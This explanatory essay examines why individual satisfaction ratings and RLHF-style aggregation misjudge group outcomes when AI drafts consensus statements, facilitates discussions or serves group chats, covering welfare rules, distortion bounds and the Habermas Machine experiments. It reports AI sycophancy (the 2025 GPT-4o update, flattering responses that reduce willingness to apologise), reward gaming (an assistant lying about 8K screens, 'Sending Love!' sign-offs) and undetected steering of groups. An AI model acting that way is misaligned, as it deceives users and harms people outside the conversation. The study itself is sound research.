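# Individual satisfaction and group results when AI mediates deliberation or shared conversations

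## What ratings record and what groups need from an AI

AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft statements that a divided group might accept, moderate live discussions and answer questions in group chats. Developers mostly judge these systems the way they judge single-user chatbots, by asking individuals how much they liked the result. A group may need other things from such a system, and individual satisfaction does not always reflect whether it provides them.

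For example, three friends might ask an AI assistant in their shared chat to plan a weekend away. Paul wants the sea, Ines wants to walk, and Ruth wants to spend less than £150, which she mentioned two days ago and has not repeated. The assistant proposes a seaside hotel near a cliff path, at £210 a head, and Paul taps the thumbs-up button under the reply. The developer's logs now contain one positive rating, which would be the same whether all three friends were delighted or Ruth was looking for a way to drop out quietly.

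Paul's thumbs up is a per-person rating, meaning one participant's score, preference or approval for an AI's output or for a discussion they took part in. Whether the friends agree, and whether Ruth can afford what they agree on, are group-level outcomes, which are results for the group as a whole.

### How assistants learn from individual preferences

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and similar signals matter because developers use them to train assistants, usually through preference training, which tunes a model towards responses that individual raters prefer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks and score each response. They then adjust the assistant so that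 its responses score higher.

The reward model commonly rests on a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two responses, the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. The model uses one r for everybody, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences. If half of them strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the picks split evenly and the best-fitting model gives A and B equal scores, just as it would if nobody cared either way. One refinement adds a factor for how consistently each rater follows r, but it still assumes a shared taste and treats dissent as carelessness. Researchers have also built personalised reward models, which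 fit each person's preferences separately. These come closer, but even good models of Paul and Ruth don't determine which of them the assistant should please.

Individual preferences also help decide which version of an assistant the public gets. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests a candidate model with a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, did well in those tests, although some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update but began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI also rewards correctness and safety, among other things, when it trains its models,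 but the update had added a new reward based on thumbs ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

All of these methods treat the user as one person with one set of wishes. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, calls this the single-user assumption. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace it to both the format of the training data and the single reward number. That format has one slot for "the user", so software that adds an assistant to a group chat typically puts everyone's messages in that slot, with each sender's name in front.

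Yang and colleagues would call each of the three friends a separate principal, meaning a person whose instructions and interests the assistant should serve. An assistant with several principals has to maximise something like a weighted sum of their interests, and somebody has to choose the weights. Training on one user at a time doesn't provide them. Yang and colleagues warn that the model may then side with whoever writes most assertively, and in the friends' chat that is probably not Ruth.

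### Three jobs, and what would count as doing them well

An AI can do three different jobs in a group. The first is to draft a consensus statement, a text meant to express a position that the members can jointly accept. The AI writes it from members' written opinions, sometimes along with their criticisms of an earlier draft. Each participant then rates how much they agree with the statement, a rating called endorsement.

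An AI can also facilitate a live discussion, as people do. It follows the conversation, summarizes it, asks questions and invites quiet members to speak, but the group makes the decision.

The AI can also be a shared assistant that several people address in the same conversation, as in the friends' chat. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, gives the assistant a speaker-labelled history and a request, and the assistant has to help the group. Some test cases contain conflicting values for the same matter, perhaps from different members, and the assistant has to work out which one is current.

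Agreement, meaning how close the members' positions are at the end compared with the start, is the obvious test of success in all three jobs. Decision quality also matters where some answers are better than others by a standard outside the discussion. The content of the decision needs its own measure, because two groups can agree equally well on different things. Steering is a shift in the decision caused by the AI's participation, whether or not anyone intended it. Two other measures are participation balance, which is how evenly the members contribute, and the position of the worst-off member, the person whom the result serves least. Researchers usually measure participation balance by counting turns or words. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring agreement, the content of decisions, participation and people's perceptions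 separately, since a good score on one is weak evidence about the rest.

These outcomes can also pull against each other. Suppose the friends privately score two plans out of ten.

| Plan | Paul | Ines | Ruth | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside hotel | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Inland hostel | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The hotel has the higher total, but the hostel is far better for the worst-off member. If Ruth says yes to the hotel so as not to hold the others up, everyone agrees, but her score is still 2. A facilitator that drew out her worry about money might well lower agreement, at least for a while, and leave her better off. If Ruth is also the only one who knows that the railway to the coast is closed that weekend, the best discussion is one in which she does most of the talking. A facilitator that evened out the turns would then hinder the decision.

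Simulations have also produced reluctant agreement like Ruth's. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) had three language models play travellers with different preferences and negotiate an itinerary. In one meeting, a traveller accepted the final plan, but a model acting as judge rated that traveller's satisfaction 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. No people took part, so the example shows only that acceptance and satisfaction can differ, not how often they do among humans.

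*MIND* (2026), another simulation of group travel planning, reports total satisfaction and fairness separately for this kind of reason. It measures fairness with Jain's index, which divides the square of the members' summed scores by the number of members times the sum of their squared scores. The index equals 1 when all members have equal scores. For the friends' scores, it is 1 for the hostel and about 0.81 for the hotel.

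### Three reasons why ratings mislead

Per-person ratings can give a false picture of a group for three separate reasons, and curing one leaves the other two in place.

Someone may combine the ratings badly. Averaging the figures above favours the hotel, 6.3 to 6.0, while comparing the lowest scores favours the hostel. Each of these is a welfare rule, a formula that turns the members' separate ratings into one score for the group. Here the choice of rule determines the result, even though all three friends have reported honestly. Preference training makes such a choice implicitly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists, among the method's built-in assumptions, that combining raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. But Paul and Ruth want different weekends, so their ratings contain no single true signal to recover.

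The second problem is that raters may not be able to see the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, and the customer, played by another language model, had to ask about them. The customer then chose a product or left without buying. The experimenters scored the real result: −1 for a purchase that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and for a suitable purchase the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. When they trained the assistant on ratings that the customer gave immediately, satisfaction rose steadily while the real result fell below zero. One assistant trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when neither did.

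Members of a group often can't tell whether they reached the right answer. In a hidden profile, a decision task in which members can identify the best option only by sharing facts they hold privately, a group may choose wrongly and never notice. Improvements may not show up in ratings either. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found that groups with an AI facilitator solved such a task considerably more often than groups without one, but members rated their group's process no differently. It is even harder for members to notice an AI steering their decision, because they would need to know what the group would have decided without it. Researchers can estimate that by running comparison groups, but participants have only their own discussion to go on.

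Finally, some of the people affected by an AI's responses may never rate them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past in a live chat with an AI that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. People whose conduct the AI endorsed rated its responses as better and put their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. They were also about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

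The study had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from the disapproval. The ratings came from only one of the two people in the quarrel, the one in the chat, and Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering responses were less likely to mention the other person. A developer who trained on those ratings would serve one side of a dispute and see nothing wrong in the data.

Chen and colleagues use the term non-user for a person who is affected by an assistant but doesn't operate it. Groups such as committees and families constantly create non-users by making decisions that bind people outside the room. In the study by Parisi and colleagues, for instance, facilitators shifted real donations between charities, but only the people in the discussions gave ratings. Ratings can also miss people who are in the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and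 colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant gave a heart reaction to about 0.1% of messages, so silence like Ruth's is normal.

### What ratings are good for

Developers still have reason to ask participants for ratings. Only participants can report whether they felt rushed or found a facilitator's interruptions irritating, and a transcript is a poor substitute for those reports. Complaints are informative even when people give praise easily. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI still held that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

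Ratings also help to predict whether people will keep using a tool, which matters because a facilitator can't help a group that has switched it off. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. Users whose share of heart reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, while the same difference in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations between users, and ten points is a very large difference when hearts are so rare, so they do not show how much a better model would improve retention. A second result is more relevant to choosing a model. Across ten versions of the assistant, a reward model trained on hearts predicted changes in the live rate of heart reactions with a correlation of 0.95.

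When the same team gave the signal the most weight, their model earned 28% more hearts than the baseline but scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Over-optimised models also began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts but had little other use.

Ratings become better evidence once the rater has seen how things turned out. Liang and colleagues showed the simulated customer the consequences of a purchase before asking for a rating. When they trained on those ratings instead, satisfaction and the real result rose together. This addresses the problem of unobserved outcomes, at least where someone can show them to the rater, but the ratings still leave out people who are not asked.

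Ratings also deserve considerable weight when groups do equally well with either design. Córdova and colleagues compared a facilitator that wrote to the whole group with one that messaged each member privately. The same number of groups reached the right answer with each. Participants rated the group-wide version more favourably, and some of those with private facilitators complained that each member was getting different messages. An organiser choosing between the two for a similar task has good reason to follow the ratings.

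## How individual ratings are combined, and what no combination can recover

For the friends' weekend, the mean and the minimum picked different plans. A third common welfare rule, the geometric mean, can differ from both. If u₁ to uₙ are the ratings that n members give an option, the three rules score it as follows:

- mean: (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n
- minimum: the lowest of u₁, …, uₙ
- geometric mean: (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

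Economists call the product in the last formula Nash welfare, and it ranks options in the same order as the geometric mean. Pairwise majority compares options two at a time, counting how many members rate each above the other, and an option that beats all the others wins.

Suppose five colleagues rate three drafts of a home-working policy from 1 to 7. The fifth has nowhere to work at home and would hate draft A.

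| Draft | Ratings | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 4.74 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 5 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 4, 4 | 5.2 | 5.10 | 4 |

Draft A has the highest mean rating, C has the highest geometric mean and B has the highest minimum. A also wins by pairwise majority, beating each of the other drafts by four votes to one.

One formula links the three averages. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used it to rank consensus statements that a language model had drafted:

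W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the mean. At α = 1 it would divide by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it, and as α grows the result approaches the minimum. In the example, A wins until α reaches about 0.71, C wins from there to 2, and B wins above 2. Whoever sets α therefore chooses the policy, and the fifteen ratings don't determine what α should be.

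### Comparing one person's 5 with another's

Each rule also depends on an assumption about what the ratings represent. The mean treats one point as worth the same to everyone. If the group moves from B to A, four colleagues gain two points each and the fifth loses four, which the mean counts as a net gain of four. The colleagues don't all have to use the same baseline, though. If one of them rates everything a point too high, the means of all three drafts rise equally and their order stays the same.

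Using the lowest rating as the group's score assumes that rating levels are comparable between people, so that one person's 4 means a worse result than another person's 5. A harsh rater who gives a 2 to anything merely tolerable would decide every vote.

The geometric mean depends on the ratios between ratings, so a fall from 2 to 1 cancels a rise from 3.5 to 7. One member can double all her ratings without changing the order of the drafts. But the method needs a meaningful zero, which a scale from 1 to 7 lacks. If the form numbers the same seven boxes from 3 to 9, A has the largest product, 19,683 against 18,432 for C, even though no one's opinion has changed. Negative ratings would make the product meaningless, so Blair and Larson (2025) use probabilities when they apply Nash welfare to drafted text in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*.

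Pairwise majority uses only each member's own order of preference, so it doesn't require comparing ratings between people, but it also ignores how much the fifth colleague dislikes A. The votes would have been the same if she had given A a 3. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If three members rank the drafts ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

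Bakker and colleagues say they assume, for simplicity, that ratings are comparable between participants. It is hard to take account of how strongly people feel without some such assumption, but the ratings themselves can't confirm it.

### What preference training does when raters disagree

Halpern and colleagues identify the welfare rule implicit in standard preference training when comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score. In this idealised case, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the response to a random alternative. Draft A scores 0.8, C scores 0.4 and B scores 0.3.

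Whether Borda favours broadly acceptable compromises over polarising options, as Halpern and colleagues say it does, depends on the number of alternatives. With three drafts, Borda picks the one that a colleague detests, but with seven, a draft that everyone ranked second would score 0.83 and beat it.

The set of alternatives can also change the winner in a less welcome way. Suppose 55% of raters prefer response X to response Y, so X wins. Then Y′ is added, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below it. X still beats each version 55 to 45, but Y beats Y′ on every ballot, which raises Y's Borda score from 0.45 to about 0.73. X's score stays at 0.55, so Y wins under Borda. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble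 many others.

Real reward models also have to score responses that nobody has compared, using one set of parameters for all responses. As a result, a fitted model can score one response higher even when every rater prefers the other. Theorists have constructed such cases for reward models that add up weighted features of a response.

Pooled comparisons only partly reflect how strongly people feel. The formula behind reward models assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more, so the consistency of their choices carries some information about the strength of their preferences. But once a preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes how often a person chooses each option. Suppose that one point on the colleagues' scale equals one point of reward. The four who prefer A to B by two points would then choose A 88% of the time, and the fifth, who prefers B by four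 points, would choose A 2% of the time. A would win 70.8% of the pooled comparisons. If the fifth colleague's preference for B grew from four points to six, that figure would fall only to 70.5%. Five people who all preferred A by 0.89 points would also produce 70.8%, so the pooled data could not distinguish them from the group in which one person strongly prefers B.

A single comparison from each person is therefore not enough to apply a rule that protects the worst-off. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater in the population, and a developer could then apply any welfare rule. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also work, and how long they take to choose provides further information.

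Training can then enlarge a majority's advantage. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this effect for two responses. Developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting from the original model, and the weaker the penalty, the more the majority dominates. If the original model gives the two responses equally often and 80% of raters prefer the first, the trained assistant gives the first response 80% of the time with a penalty weight of 1 and 94% with a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, it gives the second response about once in a million replies. This may not matter for a single shared decision, where only one option can win, but it matters more for an assistant that answers thousands of groups, because the same minority loses each time.

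Pooling also does not give each source of feedback the weight that would serve people best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how total welfare changes when one source gets slightly more weight. At the best weighting, no such change would increase total welfare. Pooled training guarantees only that the effects cancel out on average, so giving some sources more weight could still increase it.

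### How much welfare the choices lose

Theorists measure this kind of loss as distortion, the highest average utility any method could achieve divided by the average utility a given method achieves. Utility means how much a response is worth to a person. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means people get half the average utility they could have had. The theorems concern the worst-case population that fits their assumptions, so a typical group may lose much less.

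Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether preference training at least serves people well on average. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that comparisons are unlimited, and that each person's choices follow the reward-model formula applied to that person's own utilities. A number β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. They study one prompt at a time and assume that training can produce any mix of responses to it.

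If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

That is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.07 when it is 4 and 5 when it is 10. The worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably, because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

The proof uses a population whose choices look evenly split. With β at 10, suppose that just under 32% of people value one response at 1 and the other responses at 0. The rest value that first response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, because the larger group's weak preference balances the smaller group's strong one. The first response has an average utility of 0.316, while each of the others has 0.068, but no method can use those choices to identify the response with the highest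 average.

When each person gives two or more comparisons, the same bound holds for any method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others. This includes standard preference training and Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the best possible bound, with or without a limit on drift from the original model.

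Standard training does worse. Without a limit on drift from the original model, its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the bound above. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in β. In one example with three responses, most people like c very much and a slightly, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so the reward model mostly learns how often a and b beat c. The minority prefers b so strongly that b beats c slightly more often than a does, and b ends up with a higher reward than a. The original model almost never produces c, and the limit on drift keeps c rare. Training therefore pushes the assistant towards b, which only the minority likes.

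Some developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the built-in rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that if people's rankings follow a standard extension of the same choice formula, Copeland's distortion is at most twice the best possible bound.

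In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and the new paper narrows the earlier one more than it contradicts it. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the original model produces, as with the overused response c in the example.

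The reply analyses a version of RLHF that truncates the fitted rewards before training on them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the conditions for the reply's favourable result: raters must compare pairs of responses drawn independently from the original model, β must be at least 1, and comparisons must again be unlimited. Distortion then grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method, though perhaps with a larger constant. When the compared responses are distributed differently from the original model's, Oko and colleagues find that distortion grows roughly as β × B for a representative range of drift penalties. B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the original model's output. A twentyfold difference makes B about 3, so distortion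 grows slowly unless the mismatch is extreme.

A developer can therefore avoid the worst of the problem by collecting comparisons on the model's own responses, while reusing an older model's data is riskier. But both papers evaluate methods by average utility. If the colleagues' ratings were their true utilities, draft A would have a distortion of 1, and a perfect utilitarian aligner would choose it despite the fifth colleague's objections.

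### Guarantees for separate groups

Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups within a population, such as age groups or people who work from home, even when the groups overlap. Their method learns from one comparison per person and can give different responses to people in different groups. It achieves the best possible bound for every group at once, measured against the best fixed mix of responses for that group. The developer must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them in training and in use. Everyone's choices must follow the usual formula with the same β, and the method needs more data overall when groups are small. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the limit on drift allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

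They tested the method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Under the method, the worst-served of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning for the whole population and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Learning from everyone together had raised average welfare but left some groups worse off than random choice would have. In a second test, which used AI-generated ratings, random choice did much worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the six possible answers were false.

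This helps when people can have different things, as when coffee drinkers each have their own cup. But the five colleagues need one policy, so even if they know precisely what each of them wants, they still have to choose a welfare rule.

Protecting the worst-off group directly is harder when that group is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) examined a method that fits a reward model for each group and then maximises the lowest group's reward. In their test, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data shrank, because the method had too few comparisons to estimate well what the minority wanted. The minority needed about 20% of the data to come close to parity. Their alternative uses the whole dataset to learn features that all groups share, and it improved win rates by up to 20%.

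### What the members do not know

Better questions and better rules can recover more of what people want. They can't recover facts that have no effect on anyone's rating.

A small example of a hidden profile is three colleagues choosing between two suppliers. Suppose all three know the same three advantages of supplier X. Supplier Y has six equally important advantages, and each colleague knows a different two of them. If each rates a supplier by counting the advantages they know, X gets 3, 3, 3 and Y gets 2, 2, 2. X wins under the mean, the minimum, the geometric mean and majority rule, although Y is better, with six advantages to X's three.

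In a second office, all three colleagues know the same two advantages of Y, and it has no others. Each again rates X 3 and Y 2, but here X is better. Any welfare rule must give the same answer in both offices because the six ratings are the same, so it is wrong in one of them. Distortion doesn't measure this loss. A method given exactly how much each colleague wanted each supplier would have a distortion of 1 and would still wrongly choose X in the first office.

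Ratings do reflect a private fact when it changes the rating of the person who knows it. If one colleague knows that X is close to bankruptcy, she might give it a 1. The minimum would then pick Y, while the mean, the geometric mean and the majority would still pick X. But she might also have given a 1 because she dislikes X's salesman, and nobody could tell which from the number alone.

The same gap affects ratings of an AI facilitator. Suppose the first office could hold its meeting twice, starting fresh each time. One meeting has no facilitator. The other has an AI facilitator that keeps everyone relaxed and summarises neatly but never asks what each person knows about Y. The colleagues rate each meeting from 1 to 7.

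| Meeting | Ratings | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Choice | Advantages of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4, 4, 5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4 | X | 3 |
| With AI | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 | X | 3 |

Every rating rises, so every rule for combining them shows an improvement, but the office still has the worse supplier. The colleagues may well have had a better meeting, and their ratings are evidence of that.

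The facilitator could do harm without lowering the ratings. Suppose the colleagues would have pooled what they knew and chosen Y without the AI, but its early summary of X's advantages led them to settle on X. All three could still rate the meeting 6. Comparison groups without the AI would show the change in choice, but researchers would also need an independent way to judge the suppliers before they could conclude that the AI had led groups to a worse choice.

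## Consensus statements written by AI

When an AI drafts a consensus statement, researchers can ask group members whether they like the text and where they now stand on the issue. Everyone may endorse a skilfully worded compromise without changing their mind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence on both questions. It reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK that tested the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. The system is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

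### From private opinions to a shared text

The system copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator talks to each party alone and then proposes something they might all accept. Suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16. Five people each spend five minutes writing their opinion and their reasons, without seeing what the others write. A language model reads all five opinions and drafts sixteen candidate statements. A second, much smaller model takes one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that person would agree with it. The system repeats this for every pairing and turns the 80 predictions into five rankings of the candidates, one for each person.

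The system then runs a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as ballots and counting them by the Schulze method. This method compares candidates two at a time and, if the majorities form a cycle, gives the narrowest ones the least weight. Near-copies of a statement can't split the vote or add to it, so response X would still win despite the clumsy paraphrase that overturned it under Borda.

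The system repeats this process to produce several winning statements. Participants rate how much they agree with each one and how good its argument is, then rank them, and a real election under the same rule picks one. Each participant privately writes a criticism of that statement. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the initial winner and the criticisms, and participants vote again. Finally, they choose between the initial winner and the revised one. The sequence takes about 15 minutes per question.

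### What the system optimises

The researchers trained the two models only on individual judgements of text. The drafting model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. The predicting model is a personalised reward model. The researchers trained it mainly on participants' rankings, which they split into pairs and fitted with the usual formula.

The system takes the group into account when the drafting model reads all the opinions together and when the election combines the predicted rankings. The training does not reward a statement for bringing people's positions closer.

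The election also does not protect a member who objects strongly. When one option beats every other by majority, the Schulze method always picks it, so if the predictions were accurate, the system would choose draft A of the home-working policy despite the fifth colleague's objections. Any protection for her would have to come from the drafting model or from the criticism she writes in the second round.

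The system's 2022 predecessor did use welfare rules that can protect such a member. Bakker and colleagues predicted each participant's rating of each candidate statement and combined the predicted ratings with the adjustable formula from the previous section, but changing the rule made no reliable difference to the results. Several of the Habermas Machine's developers warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that such rules rely on ratings being comparable between people and may reward those who exaggerate.

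Bakker and colleagues also had the model draft statements from only some group members' opinions, without telling anyone. The members whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality no lower. A developer who asked only about quality would therefore have missed the omission.

In the Habermas Machine, a member's influence depends partly on how accurately the model predicts that member's preferences. The 2026 essay reports that the simulated election contributed more to high endorsement than any other part of the system. It also warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and that people who struggle to put their views into words could lose out too. The system would in effect cast the wrong votes for these people. As one remedy, the essay suggests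 letting members see and correct their predicted preferences.

### How participants rated the text

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly and rated them better argued.

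That is a modest lead over amateurs, and neither side had a criticism round in this test. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but their advantage in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length. A separate group of 155 outsiders judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

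The criticism round improved the ratings further. In three later sets of groups, with a total of 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply favoured text they had put more work into, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote criticisms but some of the revised statements came from a model that hadn't been given the criticisms. Participants still preferred the statements that took their criticisms into account.

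A statement can receive high endorsement from members who still disagree about the policy itself, because it can describe both where the group agrees and where it remains divided. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse such a statement because they think it came from a fair process, even when it doesn't fully match their own view.

### What changed in the groups

For that reason, the researchers measured people's positions separately, before the first discussion and after the last. They scored group agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on one side of the issue and the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60.

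The agreement index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups. It rises by 40 points when one member of a five-person group switches from the minority to the majority, so an average gain of eight points is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of discussions that ended with all five members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, with similar shifts in the others. The index counts only which side each person is on, so it doesn't register a move from strong to mild opposition.

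Participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement, over the opinion they had originally written, as the best expression of what they now thought. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least a quarter of cases people reported no change of view but still preferred the group's wording to their own.

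The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected the other members' initial views. Tessler and colleagues suggest that accepting a statement may help people change their positions, although people who were already inclined to change might also have rated the statement more highly.

In another 75 groups, participants rated one another's written opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement did not change. This is good evidence that the convergence in the mediated groups came from more than reading other people's opinions. But the 75 groups also had no criticism round, so some of the difference could come from the extra thinking and writing the mediated groups did.

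The benefit may not depend on an AI mediator. In an exploratory analysis of the contest with human mediators, positions converged to a similar degree in the rounds that the humans won. The AI had a clearer advantage in speed, producing a statement in seconds while the humans took several minutes.

### Minority views in the text and in the group

Members disagreed at the start of about 77% of the discussions. To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a model that turns text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and placed every opinion and group statement along it. The positions of people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the stances they had reported, so the method captures much, but not all, of what people thought.

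The minority made up 29% of members on average, and the initial statements gave its opinions a proportional weight of 0.29. After members criticised these statements, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the initial statements leaned towards the majority and so drew more objections from the minority.

The participants themselves, however, tended to move towards the majority. The majority gained members in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. A statement can therefore give a minority more than its proportional weight while the group shifts towards the majority, and counting whose views appear in the statement would not reveal that shift. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of their statements leaned that way, and concluded that mere repetition of the majority's view didn't cause the shift.

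### A citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023 the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people recruited to match the UK population by the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps to run citizens' assemblies. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions, which followed the discussion stage of an assembly but included no expert testimony. Endorsement was about as high as before, and group agreement rose again.

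All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether views in separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for shifts in views on encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero. Views on Brexit didn't change.

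Groups could move in parallel like this because good arguments arose in many of them, or because the AI steered them. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side of their own middle opinion moved further towards agreement, and found no significant relationship. This makes one kind of steering less likely, but the test did not cover which reasons the AI selected or how persuasively it presented them. No comparison groups discussed the same nine questions without the AI.

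The study also had no outside standard for judging whether the new positions were better. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues note that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

### Searching for text that the least satisfied member can accept

The Habermas Machine writes complete statements and then chooses among them, whereas Blair and Larson apply a welfare rule while the text is being written. They represent each member by a language model given that member's opinion, and use it to estimate how likely the member would be to write each next token (a word or part of a word). A text's score for a member is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. They aim to find the text whose lowest score among the members is as high as possible.

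Checking every possible text would take too long, so one version of the method, beam search, keeps the four most promising beginnings at each step and extends them. Another version looks four tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Looking ahead matters because a method that always picks the safest next word tends to hedge. It avoids contentious openings, even when a later qualification could make the sentence acceptable to everyone.

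Blair and Larson compare methods using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity is 1/p, where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each token. They calculate it separately for each member and report the highest (worst) figure, which they call egalitarian perplexity.

| Method | Average egalitarian perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
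| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, rebuilt with a newer model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

A score of 2.87 means that even the worst-matched member's model gave each token a probability of about 35%, compared with about 6% for the original Habermas Machine. But beam search optimised the same quantity that the test measured. The original Habermas Machine statements also came from a different language model, so they may have been rated less likely partly because of their style. Comparing beam search with the best of four drafts is fairer, because the same model wrote both and the best draft was chosen using the same measure.

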